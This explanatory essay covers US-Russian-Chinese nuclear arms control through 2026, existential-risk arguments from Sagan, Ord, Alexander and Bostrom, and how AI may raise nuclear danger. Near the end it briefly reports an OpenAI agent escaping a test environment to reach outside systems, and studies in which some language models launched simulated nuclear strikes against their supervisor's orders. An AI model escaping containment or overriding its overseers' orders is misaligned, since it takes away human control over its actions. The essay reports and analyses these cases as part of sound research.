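The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The next day Russia abandoned START II, an unimplemented treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The system the Americans built has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack. But Russia had no assurance that the United States would not build many more, which is a commitment problem. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons as an answer to American defences. One was a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia says flew more than 14,000 kilometres in a 2025 test.

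In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it and said that American launchers in Romania could fire such missiles too. The United States withdrew over the alleged violation in August 2019, and the treaty ended. It also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, could build these missiles without limit.

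Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. He argued that he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while they and their allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. As far as outsiders could tell, both sides stayed at or close to the limits for the treaty's last three years, during the worst crisis in their relations since the Cold War.

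In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *Reuters*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, adds that he also wanted the United States not to upset the balance by building up missile defences. Donald Trump called the idea "good" but never accepted it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in more than fifty years.

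US officials justified letting the limits lapse by arguing that they covered too little. AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US official responsible for arms control, called New START "flawed" because it left out China and some kinds of nuclear weapon. Russia has nearly 1,800 short-range warheads that the treaty did not count. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that an agreement that did not address China's build-up would make the United States less safe.

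That objection is reasonable against another long treaty but weak against a one-year extension. China's stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and could not have changed the balance much in a year. Putin's condition on missile defence was harder for Trump to accept, because he plans a large new system, Golden Dome, which SIPRI reports could cost $1.2 trillion. The expiry was probably a coordination failure, but only if Putin would have accepted the limits without that condition.

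### From February to December 2026

The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States both wanted talks as soon as possible. The news site Axios had reported a possible informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months, but Putin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American officials arranged separate meetings with the Russians and the Chinese in Geneva later that month. By August there was no dialogue, and a source told Kommersant that Russia saw no point in proposing anything further (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

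The NPT's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

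Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that in 2015 and 2022 the conference also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such disputes. Keeping them out would be hard because delegates from 130 states attend and decide by consensus, so any state can block the result over its own dispute.

Along with Iran, US-Russian arms control was a problem. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Nonproliferation Treaty remains in force, but states without nuclear weapons may see less reason to keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals.

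The United States also accuses China of conducting a small nuclear test explosion in June 2020. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that in August 2026 the American official Christopher Yeaw cited suspected Chinese tests to justify preparing to resume American ones. The two governments have been quietly discussing the accusation. In October, officials from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises met in New York to discuss their nuclear policies. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of the five had publicly described the results.

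On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, a subject that now extends to AI, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no limits or timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China (*Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

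Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The statement alone is therefore a poor guide to what will follow. Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that no arms control negotiations were under way by December.

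### The three-power problem

Adding China to arms control between the United States and Russia is hard because American and Russian demands could conflict. Let *U*, *R* and *C* be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. If the United States insists on matching its two rivals combined, *U* must be at least *R* + *C*. If Russia insists on matching the United States, *R* must be at least *U*. Both demands can be met only if *R* is at least *R* + *C*, which requires China to have no warheads.

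Suppose the United States and Russia start with 1,550 warheads each and China has 600. The United States builds up to 2,150 to match the other two combined, Russia follows, and the United States then needs 2,750. Every round adds 600 warheads to each of the two arsenals, even if China never builds another.

Either side can stop the chase by making a concession. If the United States settles for 90 per cent of the combined Russian and Chinese total while Russia still insists on equality with the United States, both stop at 5,400 warheads. At 70 per cent, both stop at 1,400, which is less than New START allowed. But if China reaches 1,000 warheads, both stop at about 2,330 under the 70 per cent rule.

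Russian officials argue that any wider treaty should include Britain and France. If Russia went further and insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France combined, this would conflict with an American demand to match Russia and China combined, even if China disarmed. Britain and France have 515 warheads between them and China has 620, so the two demands would be 1,135 warheads apart however many the United States and Russia each had.

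Whether the United States needs to match the combined total of Russia and China depends on what its weapons are for. If it plans to destroy its opponents' missiles, it needs more warheads whenever either opponent builds more silos, and China has recently loaded hundreds of missiles into silos. If it only needs to retaliate, it can rely on submarines that neither opponent can find. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. If later governments agree, the problem is largely self-imposed, but it is real for those who argue that the United States must be able to fight Russia and China at the same time.

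China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, though Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen. China has its own reason to wait, because a limit now would lock in its smaller arsenal. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country. Unequal limits are possible, but they can be fragile. Japan accepted a smaller navy than the United States in 1922 and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

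On the day of the summit, Trump said that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If he meant warheads in the military stockpile, the United States would keep 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. But Russia would have 4,400 unless it cut too, so even a deal between the United States and China would need Russia's consent.

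The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* discusses a common limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the New START figure. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed it even if it fills all its launchers. Having the same ceiling as the others should help China accept the limit, but the United States, with 700 launchers, could still face a combined 1,400 from Russia and China. Kimball instead proposes that the five NPT nuclear powers freeze their forces at their present size. Both ideas require the United States to stop insisting on matching Russia's and China's combined total, and without inspections both could collapse over a suspicion of cheating.

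Agreements that don't limit weapons avoid this arithmetic. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers advance notice of missile launches among the more feasible first steps for the three powers. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests in 2024 and 2026. Such notice would have been useful in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch set off one of the four serious American alerts of that period.

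## 1980s to 2020s: the claim extended from nuclear weapons to technology in general

Cold War treaties dealt with one weapon or one kind of test at a time. Meanwhile, some scientists and philosophers came to see the bomb as the first case of a larger problem. If technology keeps producing new ways to destroy a civilisation, and rivals struggle to agree on controls for each one, humanity would face the same problem with another technology even after solving it for nuclear weapons.

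### Power and wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan came to this idea through the search for life on other planets. In *Cosmos* (1980) he guessed that technological civilisations have arisen at some time on about a billion planets in our galaxy. If each destroys itself within decades of inventing the radio telescope, it lasts for about a hundred-millionth of its planet's life, so only about ten exist at once. If one in a hundred survives its "technological adolescence" and then lasts as long as its planet, there are about ten million. The lack of detected signals fits the lower figure, but it would also fit a galaxy where life rarely begins, so it is poor evidence that civilisations destroy themselves.

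In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) Sagan wrote that humanity had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Even protective inventions worried him, because a system that could push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it, and harmless ones are far more common. Rivals would therefore have to agree on who controlled the system.

The philosopher Toby Ord made Sagan's contrast the basis of *The Precipice* (2020). Ord argues that humanity's power overtook its wisdom on 16 July 1945, the day of the first atomic test. Until then the main threats to human survival were natural, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The risk from these must be low, because our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord puts the total risk of extinction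 or a permanent loss of humanity's potential in the next century at 1 in 6, and the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000.

Nuclear war contributes only 1 in 1,000 to Ord's total, because he thinks some people would probably survive and recover. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and AI that does not share human aims 1 in 10. Humanity's record of survival supports the low figure for natural risks, but no comparable record exists for the other risks, and Ord's figures for them are personal judgements.

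Ord attributes the neglect of these risks partly to the fact that everyone benefits from a safer world, whoever pays for it. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and be worth $200 billion to humanity. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would receive $8 billion of that benefit, so it would refuse to pay for the measure alone. This kind of coordination failure can occur without hostility between countries.

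### Competition that nobody wants

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a harsher mechanism in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after a god of child sacrifice. One competitor gives up something that all of them value to gain an advantage. Once its rivals do the same, they have all lost what they gave up and none of them has an advantage.

One of Alexander's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, each of whom owns a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But if only one farmer switches off his filter, he earns $999. He earns $299 more with his filter off than on, however many others pollute.

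In another example, Alexander imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the rule, but none can safely break it alone. If everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, so this case is closer to the assurance problem. A public announcement that everyone believed could end the shocks, but it would not keep the filters running. Alexander uses one name for both problems, which makes them look more alike than they are.

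Alexander concedes that most competition is not this destructive. A coffee plantation, for instance, has to treat its workers well enough to keep them. He fears that technology will remove such limits, as a coffee-picking machine would by replacing the workers. He hopes for an AI with human values that could overrule every competitor, which would leave one actor dominant.

People sometimes escape these traps with much less. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom described fishers at Alanya in Turkey who had been fighting over the best spots. They began to draw lots for starting places each September and move along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to notice because the person whose turn it was would be there. Like the fishers, the nuclear powers are few and meet repeatedly, which should help them, but they may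 not recover from a failure as easily as a fisher recovers from losing a day's catch.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and notes that people cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

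Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If Szilard had asked colleagues to keep quiet, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students it expelled would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Foreign physicists would have made the discovery anyway. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope that bomb-making skills could fade would not apply, because there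 would be hardly any skill to lose.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The world is semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate on vital security matters, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

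Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It sets no date, so no amount of safe history could refute it. It is more useful for sorting dangers by their cause:

| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | Example | Could agreement among states prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | No, because they would all choose to go ahead |
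| **1** | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Only if every state also polices its own people very closely |
| **2a** | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Yes, if they can make it hold |
| **2b** | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Yes, if states enforce it at home |

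Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" scenario in which missile submarines were easy to track, warheads were more fragile, and nobody could detect a launch. Neither superpower could then have relied on retaliating, and Schelling's reciprocal fear might have led to war. The real Cold War may have come closer to this than most strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time his forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

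Harm that comes from many people's small actions is hard to prevent by appealing to conscience. Bostrom imagines an action that would ruin civilisation if half of humanity took it, and asks what share of their income it would have to save people before half of them did. He suspects less than 1 per cent. Even if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt them, this would help only where the action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

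Some dangers that look purely technical can also be coordination failures, and so support the central claim. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Suppose the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom would classify any resulting disaster as a failure of incentives, since a coordinated world would have waited.

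### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing especially dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks. This delays the danger but may not provide a lasting defence.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the danger from weapons that are easy to make. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Reducing the group to 500 helps only if the disaster needs more than 500 of them. Measured in powers of ten, 500 to 1,000 is about a tenth of the whole range, so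 the risk falls by about a tenth.

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with an extreme example, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

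Such policing would not stop a state from launching a first strike, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their people. Preventing such strikes would require an authority that could enforce disarmament or keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter states from cheating. He adds that a single superpower strong enough to impose its will on the rest could, in principle, also prevent them.

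He argues that these capacities may have to exist before the danger is visible, since a blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction tomorrow. One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

### The risk of tyranny

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world state would become a soulless despotism, and Einstein admitted a similar fear when he proposed a world government. Citizens of a bad government can now flee abroad or see that people live better elsewhere, but a bad world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show that its methods were failing. Bostrom raises a similar objection and says his argument is one reason for stronger governance, to be weighed against others.

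The risk of catastrophe is hard to weigh against the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose a world government would halve Ord's 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe, a reduction of about 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophes prevented, the government would be worth having only if it raised the chance of such tyranny by less than 8 points. Nobody can estimate either change precisely enough to make that comparison.

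Defenders of strong governance reply that a world authority could have narrow powers. Bostrom's argument requires it only to prevent the worst disasters, and he suggests that several independent bodies might have to consent before anyone could use a surveillance system. He also suggests that a system built calmly might be less oppressive than one built in panic after an attack. But an authority must be stronger than a great power to stop it from building a forbidden weapon. Limits on the authority would then depend on its own restraint, which is the commitment problem again.

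Bess hopes to avoid a sudden transfer of power by building cooperation gradually, and likens small reforms to compound interest. Gradual reform is less dangerous than a sudden transfer, but it might be too slow if a black ball technology appears.

The objection is strongest against universal surveillance, because the case for it depends on weapons that almost anyone could use. The evidence for such weapons is still thin. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people with the skill for such an attack have rarely wanted to carry one out, and that AI could give the skill to people who do. If so, governments can start by restricting that help and the materials required, which is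 far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. States have also made striking first less tempting by hiding missiles at sea and limiting missile defences, without needing a world government.

### Does agreement really lag?

Nobody can measure wisdom directly, but it is possible to count the years between a danger and an agreement:

| Danger | Starting point | Agreement | Years | Left open |
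|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | First explosion, 1945 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 18 | Underground tests and the weapons themselves |
| **Ozone loss** | Scientific hypothesis, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | About half of the main chemicals' use, at first |
| **Weapons in orbit** | First satellite, 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 10 | Missiles that only pass through space |
| **Global warming** | US National Academy of Sciences report, 1979 | Climate convention, 1992 | 13 | Binding limits on emissions |
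| **Use of biological weapons** | German sabotage with anthrax, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 | Making and storing them |
| **Possession of biological weapons** | The same, 1915 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 57 | Inspections |

The results depend heavily on the starting point. The test ban came 25 years after the discovery of nuclear fission, but only nine after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Montreal Protocol came 59 years after the invention of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer, but only two years after British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments can evidently act quickly once the harm is visible, but this helps little if the first visible harm is a catastrophe.

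An agreement also doesn't always solve the problem. The number of nuclear warheads kept rising for 23 years after the test ban. The Montreal Protocol did much better. It first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and within a few years they had agreed to end it almost completely. This is good evidence for Bess's view that small steps can build on one another.

But ozone was an easier problem. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were feasible. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts in the original protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. If that was roughly right, the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Other countries' incentives changed because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and because rich members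 soon set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

The history of biological weapons shows that signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons altogether, whereas the great powers have never agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons. President Richard Nixon had already given up the American programme, partly because he saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which still has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992.

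The table makes coordination look better than it is by leaving out dangers on which states have never agreed, but it also leaves out many dangers that were avoided early, which has the opposite effect. In 1995, for example, governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely. In 1975, two years after biologists first moved genes between organisms, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for their own experiments. Critics are right that lists of failures are a biased sample, because people seldom remember disasters that did not happen.

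Critics can also point out that technology helps people coordinate. Scientists needed instruments to find the ozone hole, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow depended on a cable. Bostrom replies that technology is improving governments' ability to watch their own citizens much faster than their ability to settle disputes with one another.

These cases suggest that a first agreement on a serious danger often takes ten to twenty years and that a good one takes longer, but they do not show that agreement is getting slower. Whether this pace is too slow depends on how much time there is to act on a given technology.

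### AI company leaders adopt the argument

By the mid-2020s the claim was commonly applied to technology in general. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created its Doomsday Clock in 1947 to warn about nuclear weapons. When it moved the clock to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025, it cited climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons.

Amodei's title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei doubts that human institutions are mature enough for powerful AI, and describes a "trap" in which AI is too valuable for people to restrain themselves from building it. He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue.

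In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. At that speed, even the ten years it took to agree on weapons in orbit would be far too long. But Amodei is comparing the speed of AI with that of the US Congress, whose slowness is a different problem from the inability of rivals to trust each other.

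Anthropic made the point about rivals that same month, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

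These people know the technology well, but they also have an interest in believing that restraint by one company is pointless, because that belief excuses them for carrying on. Their statement asked for the means to slow down but did not commit anyone to doing so. It may still have been useful, because the signatures showed each company that some of its rivals' leaders would also like the option of slowing down. Plous argued that the superpowers lacked this kind of knowledge, since each wanted mutual restraint but thought the other wanted to get ahead. Chinese companies and the Chinese government learn much less from the statement about what the United States would do.

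## 2018 to 2026: how AI adds to nuclear danger

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worried mainly about where AI development itself might lead. Since at least 2018, defence researchers have asked more narrowly how AI could affect the balance between nuclear-armed states, even if nobody put it in charge of a weapon. That year Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research institute, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. They warned that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, possibly just by making one side believe that the other could find its missiles.

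Most later work deals with three possibilities. AI could expose missiles and submarines that now survive by hiding, it could leave leaders with less time to decide and more reliant on automated warning, and it could change the advice they receive. Public evidence is best on advice, because anyone can test a language model on an imaginary crisis, while navies keep their ability to track submarines secret.

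### Finding hidden weapons

A second-strike capability depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find. Missiles on trucks are the hardest to find on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a survey that the US Air Force commissioned found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

Sensors have improved since then. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and there are now enough satellites to photograph the same road many times a day. Image-recognition software can search all these pictures, which are too many for human analysts to look at, and compare what it finds with intercepted radio signals and a launcher's past movements.

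Speed matters because the launcher can drive away. Suppose it travels at 40 kilometres an hour, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. If the attacker last saw the launcher an hour before the warhead lands, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area 100 times as large as one warhead covers. If the attacker last saw it 15 minutes before, the area is only about six times as large. Faster software therefore greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, but it cannot shorten the flight, which takes about half an hour for a missile from another continent.

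Launchers are hard to recognise reliably because they are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million lorries. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers, but also mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, will report 99 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones. Repeated pictures and other kinds of sensor can remove many of these errors, but the defender can cause more with decoys or with camouflage patterns that confuse the software. It can also keep launchers in tunnels, move them when no satellite is overhead, and jam the radar.

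An attacker also has to find almost all of the launchers. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five will survive on average, and its chance of destroying them all is below 1 per cent. Five surviving missiles are enough to devastate several cities unless missile defences stop them, so better detection and better defences are more threatening together than separately.

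Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI can help to pick out the faint, regular noise of machinery in recordings from many underwater microphones, and it can steer cheap drones that carry more microphones. But physics still limits the range of detection. A submarine's magnetic disturbance, for example, weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector eight times as sensitive reaches only twice as far. A drone that could hear a submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching a million square kilometres of ocean would take nearly 13,000 drones.

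A submarine is easier to follow from its port or through a narrow strait, so countries with few submarines and predictable routes are more vulnerable. Countermeasures include quieter engines, decoys that imitate a submarine's noise, escorts near port, and missiles that can reach their targets from protected waters near home.

AI could also expose the people who run nuclear forces. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative that draws on interviews with 32 experts, covers new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces. It draws particular attention to attacks that use AI and large collections of data to target the staff responsible for nuclear security. Even the crew of an almost silent submarine have phones, bank accounts and families that an attacker could target. AI can also help with defence. The Washington research institute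 CNAS (2025) recommends investing in AI to protect satellites and computer networks, so that rivals have less reason to attack them in a crisis.

A disarming strike against Russia or the United States still looks out of reach, but smaller arsenals are more exposed. In the assurance problem, the confidence a state needs before it will show restraint depends on what it believes its rival's counterforce weapons can do, so exaggerated claims about AI could be enough to make it arm, even if the technology disappoints. Reassurance is also harder with AI than with ships and missiles, because a navy can scrap a submarine-hunting ship in front of inspectors but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a program.

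A state that fears an attack could destroy its nuclear weapons can build more of them, as China is doing, partly for this reason. It can let local commanders fire them if they lose contact with the capital. Or it can plan to launch as soon as its warning system detects incoming missiles, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### Less time, and more trust in the warning

AI can shorten the time for decisions by speeding up the fighting around them, though it does not make missiles fly faster. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, which will leave commanders less time for judgement. He also worries that autonomous weapons might attack an opponent's nuclear infrastructure during a conventional war and provoke a nuclear reply.

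*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the armed services. One of the strategy's five priorities is to connect nuclear command, control and communications to the rest of this system. It has three stages (sense, make sense and act) and uses AI mainly in the second, to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide sooner. Once the systems are connected, software that the Pentagon bought to win a fast conventional war could supply much of what a president knows when deciding about nuclear weapons.

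People also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, sees this as part of a larger problem. He thinks the greatest risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons than from its effect on what commanders believe and how fast they decide (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

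But AI could also make false alarms rarer. The NTI report (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists greater confidence in warning as one of three opportunities. Software can check every sensor continuously and without fatigue, recognise a failing part, and compare a suspected launch with thousands of earlier ones. In June 1980, it might have detected that the reported number of incoming missiles was changing in a way that didn't fit a real attack. If software could finish an analysis in one minute instead of the current five, leaders could use the other four to check the result.

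Whether this makes war less likely also depends on how people respond to the remaining alarms. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on any night is one in a million. Then about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If AI cuts false alarms to one night in 10,000, still only about one alarm in 100 is real. But officers who seldom see an error may come to believe every alarm. If they become twenty times as likely to act on an alarm, the danger from false alarms doubles, even though there are a tenth as many.

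Engineers also have little relevant data for training AI to detect a nuclear missile attack. Nobody has ever launched one, so the software has to learn from tests, space launches and simulations. It is most likely to be wrong with high confidence when it encounters an unfamiliar pattern, like the sunlight on clouds that set off the alarm Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983. An enemy could also feed it misleading signals.

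AI's place in the warning system matters as much as its accuracy. Two sensors that each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 will do so together on one night in a million, but only if their errors are unrelated. If the same program interprets both, a single flaw can cause both to give false alarms at once. A system that combined all the data into a single estimate would also hide contradictions like those that exposed the American fault of 1980. It is safer to use AI to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, and to let officers see each source separately.

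Other countermeasures deliberately slow nuclear decisions. Gryazin argues for such measures in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a response to a July 2026 appeal about AI and nuclear weapons from Nobel laureates and other experts. Kimball wants states to give up plans for immediate retaliation and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-driven actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Gryazin points to a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The incident is a good reason not to rely on a developer's assurances about how its model will behave, though it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

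### The first experiments on advice

Leaders in a crisis usually choose among options that their staff have prepared. Kimball fears that leaders will get their options from an algorithm that neglects more creative solutions. An adviser that leaves out a good option can affect the outcome even if it has no authority to launch a weapon. Since 2024, researchers have tested what language models recommend in imaginary crises.

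Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models lead invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions, which could range from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of extreme violence or nuclear use. Peaceful actions were still more common. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but later studies have found similar problems. Xu and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, tested 12 newer models, and some launched a simulated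 nuclear strike against their supervisor's orders.

One early game seemed to give the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait that George Mason University ran in December 2023. In the scenario, Chinese ships blocked attempts to help a disabled American destroyer in the strait. A team of people played the senior American officials managing the crisis. In a parallel game, OpenAI's GPT-4 played the same officials, and people only entered the prompts. Another group of people played China against each team separately.

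GPT-4 was more cautious than the human team. It favoured high-level diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation, whereas the human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. China backed down when it faced the human team, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's obvious efforts to avoid a fight encouraged the attack.

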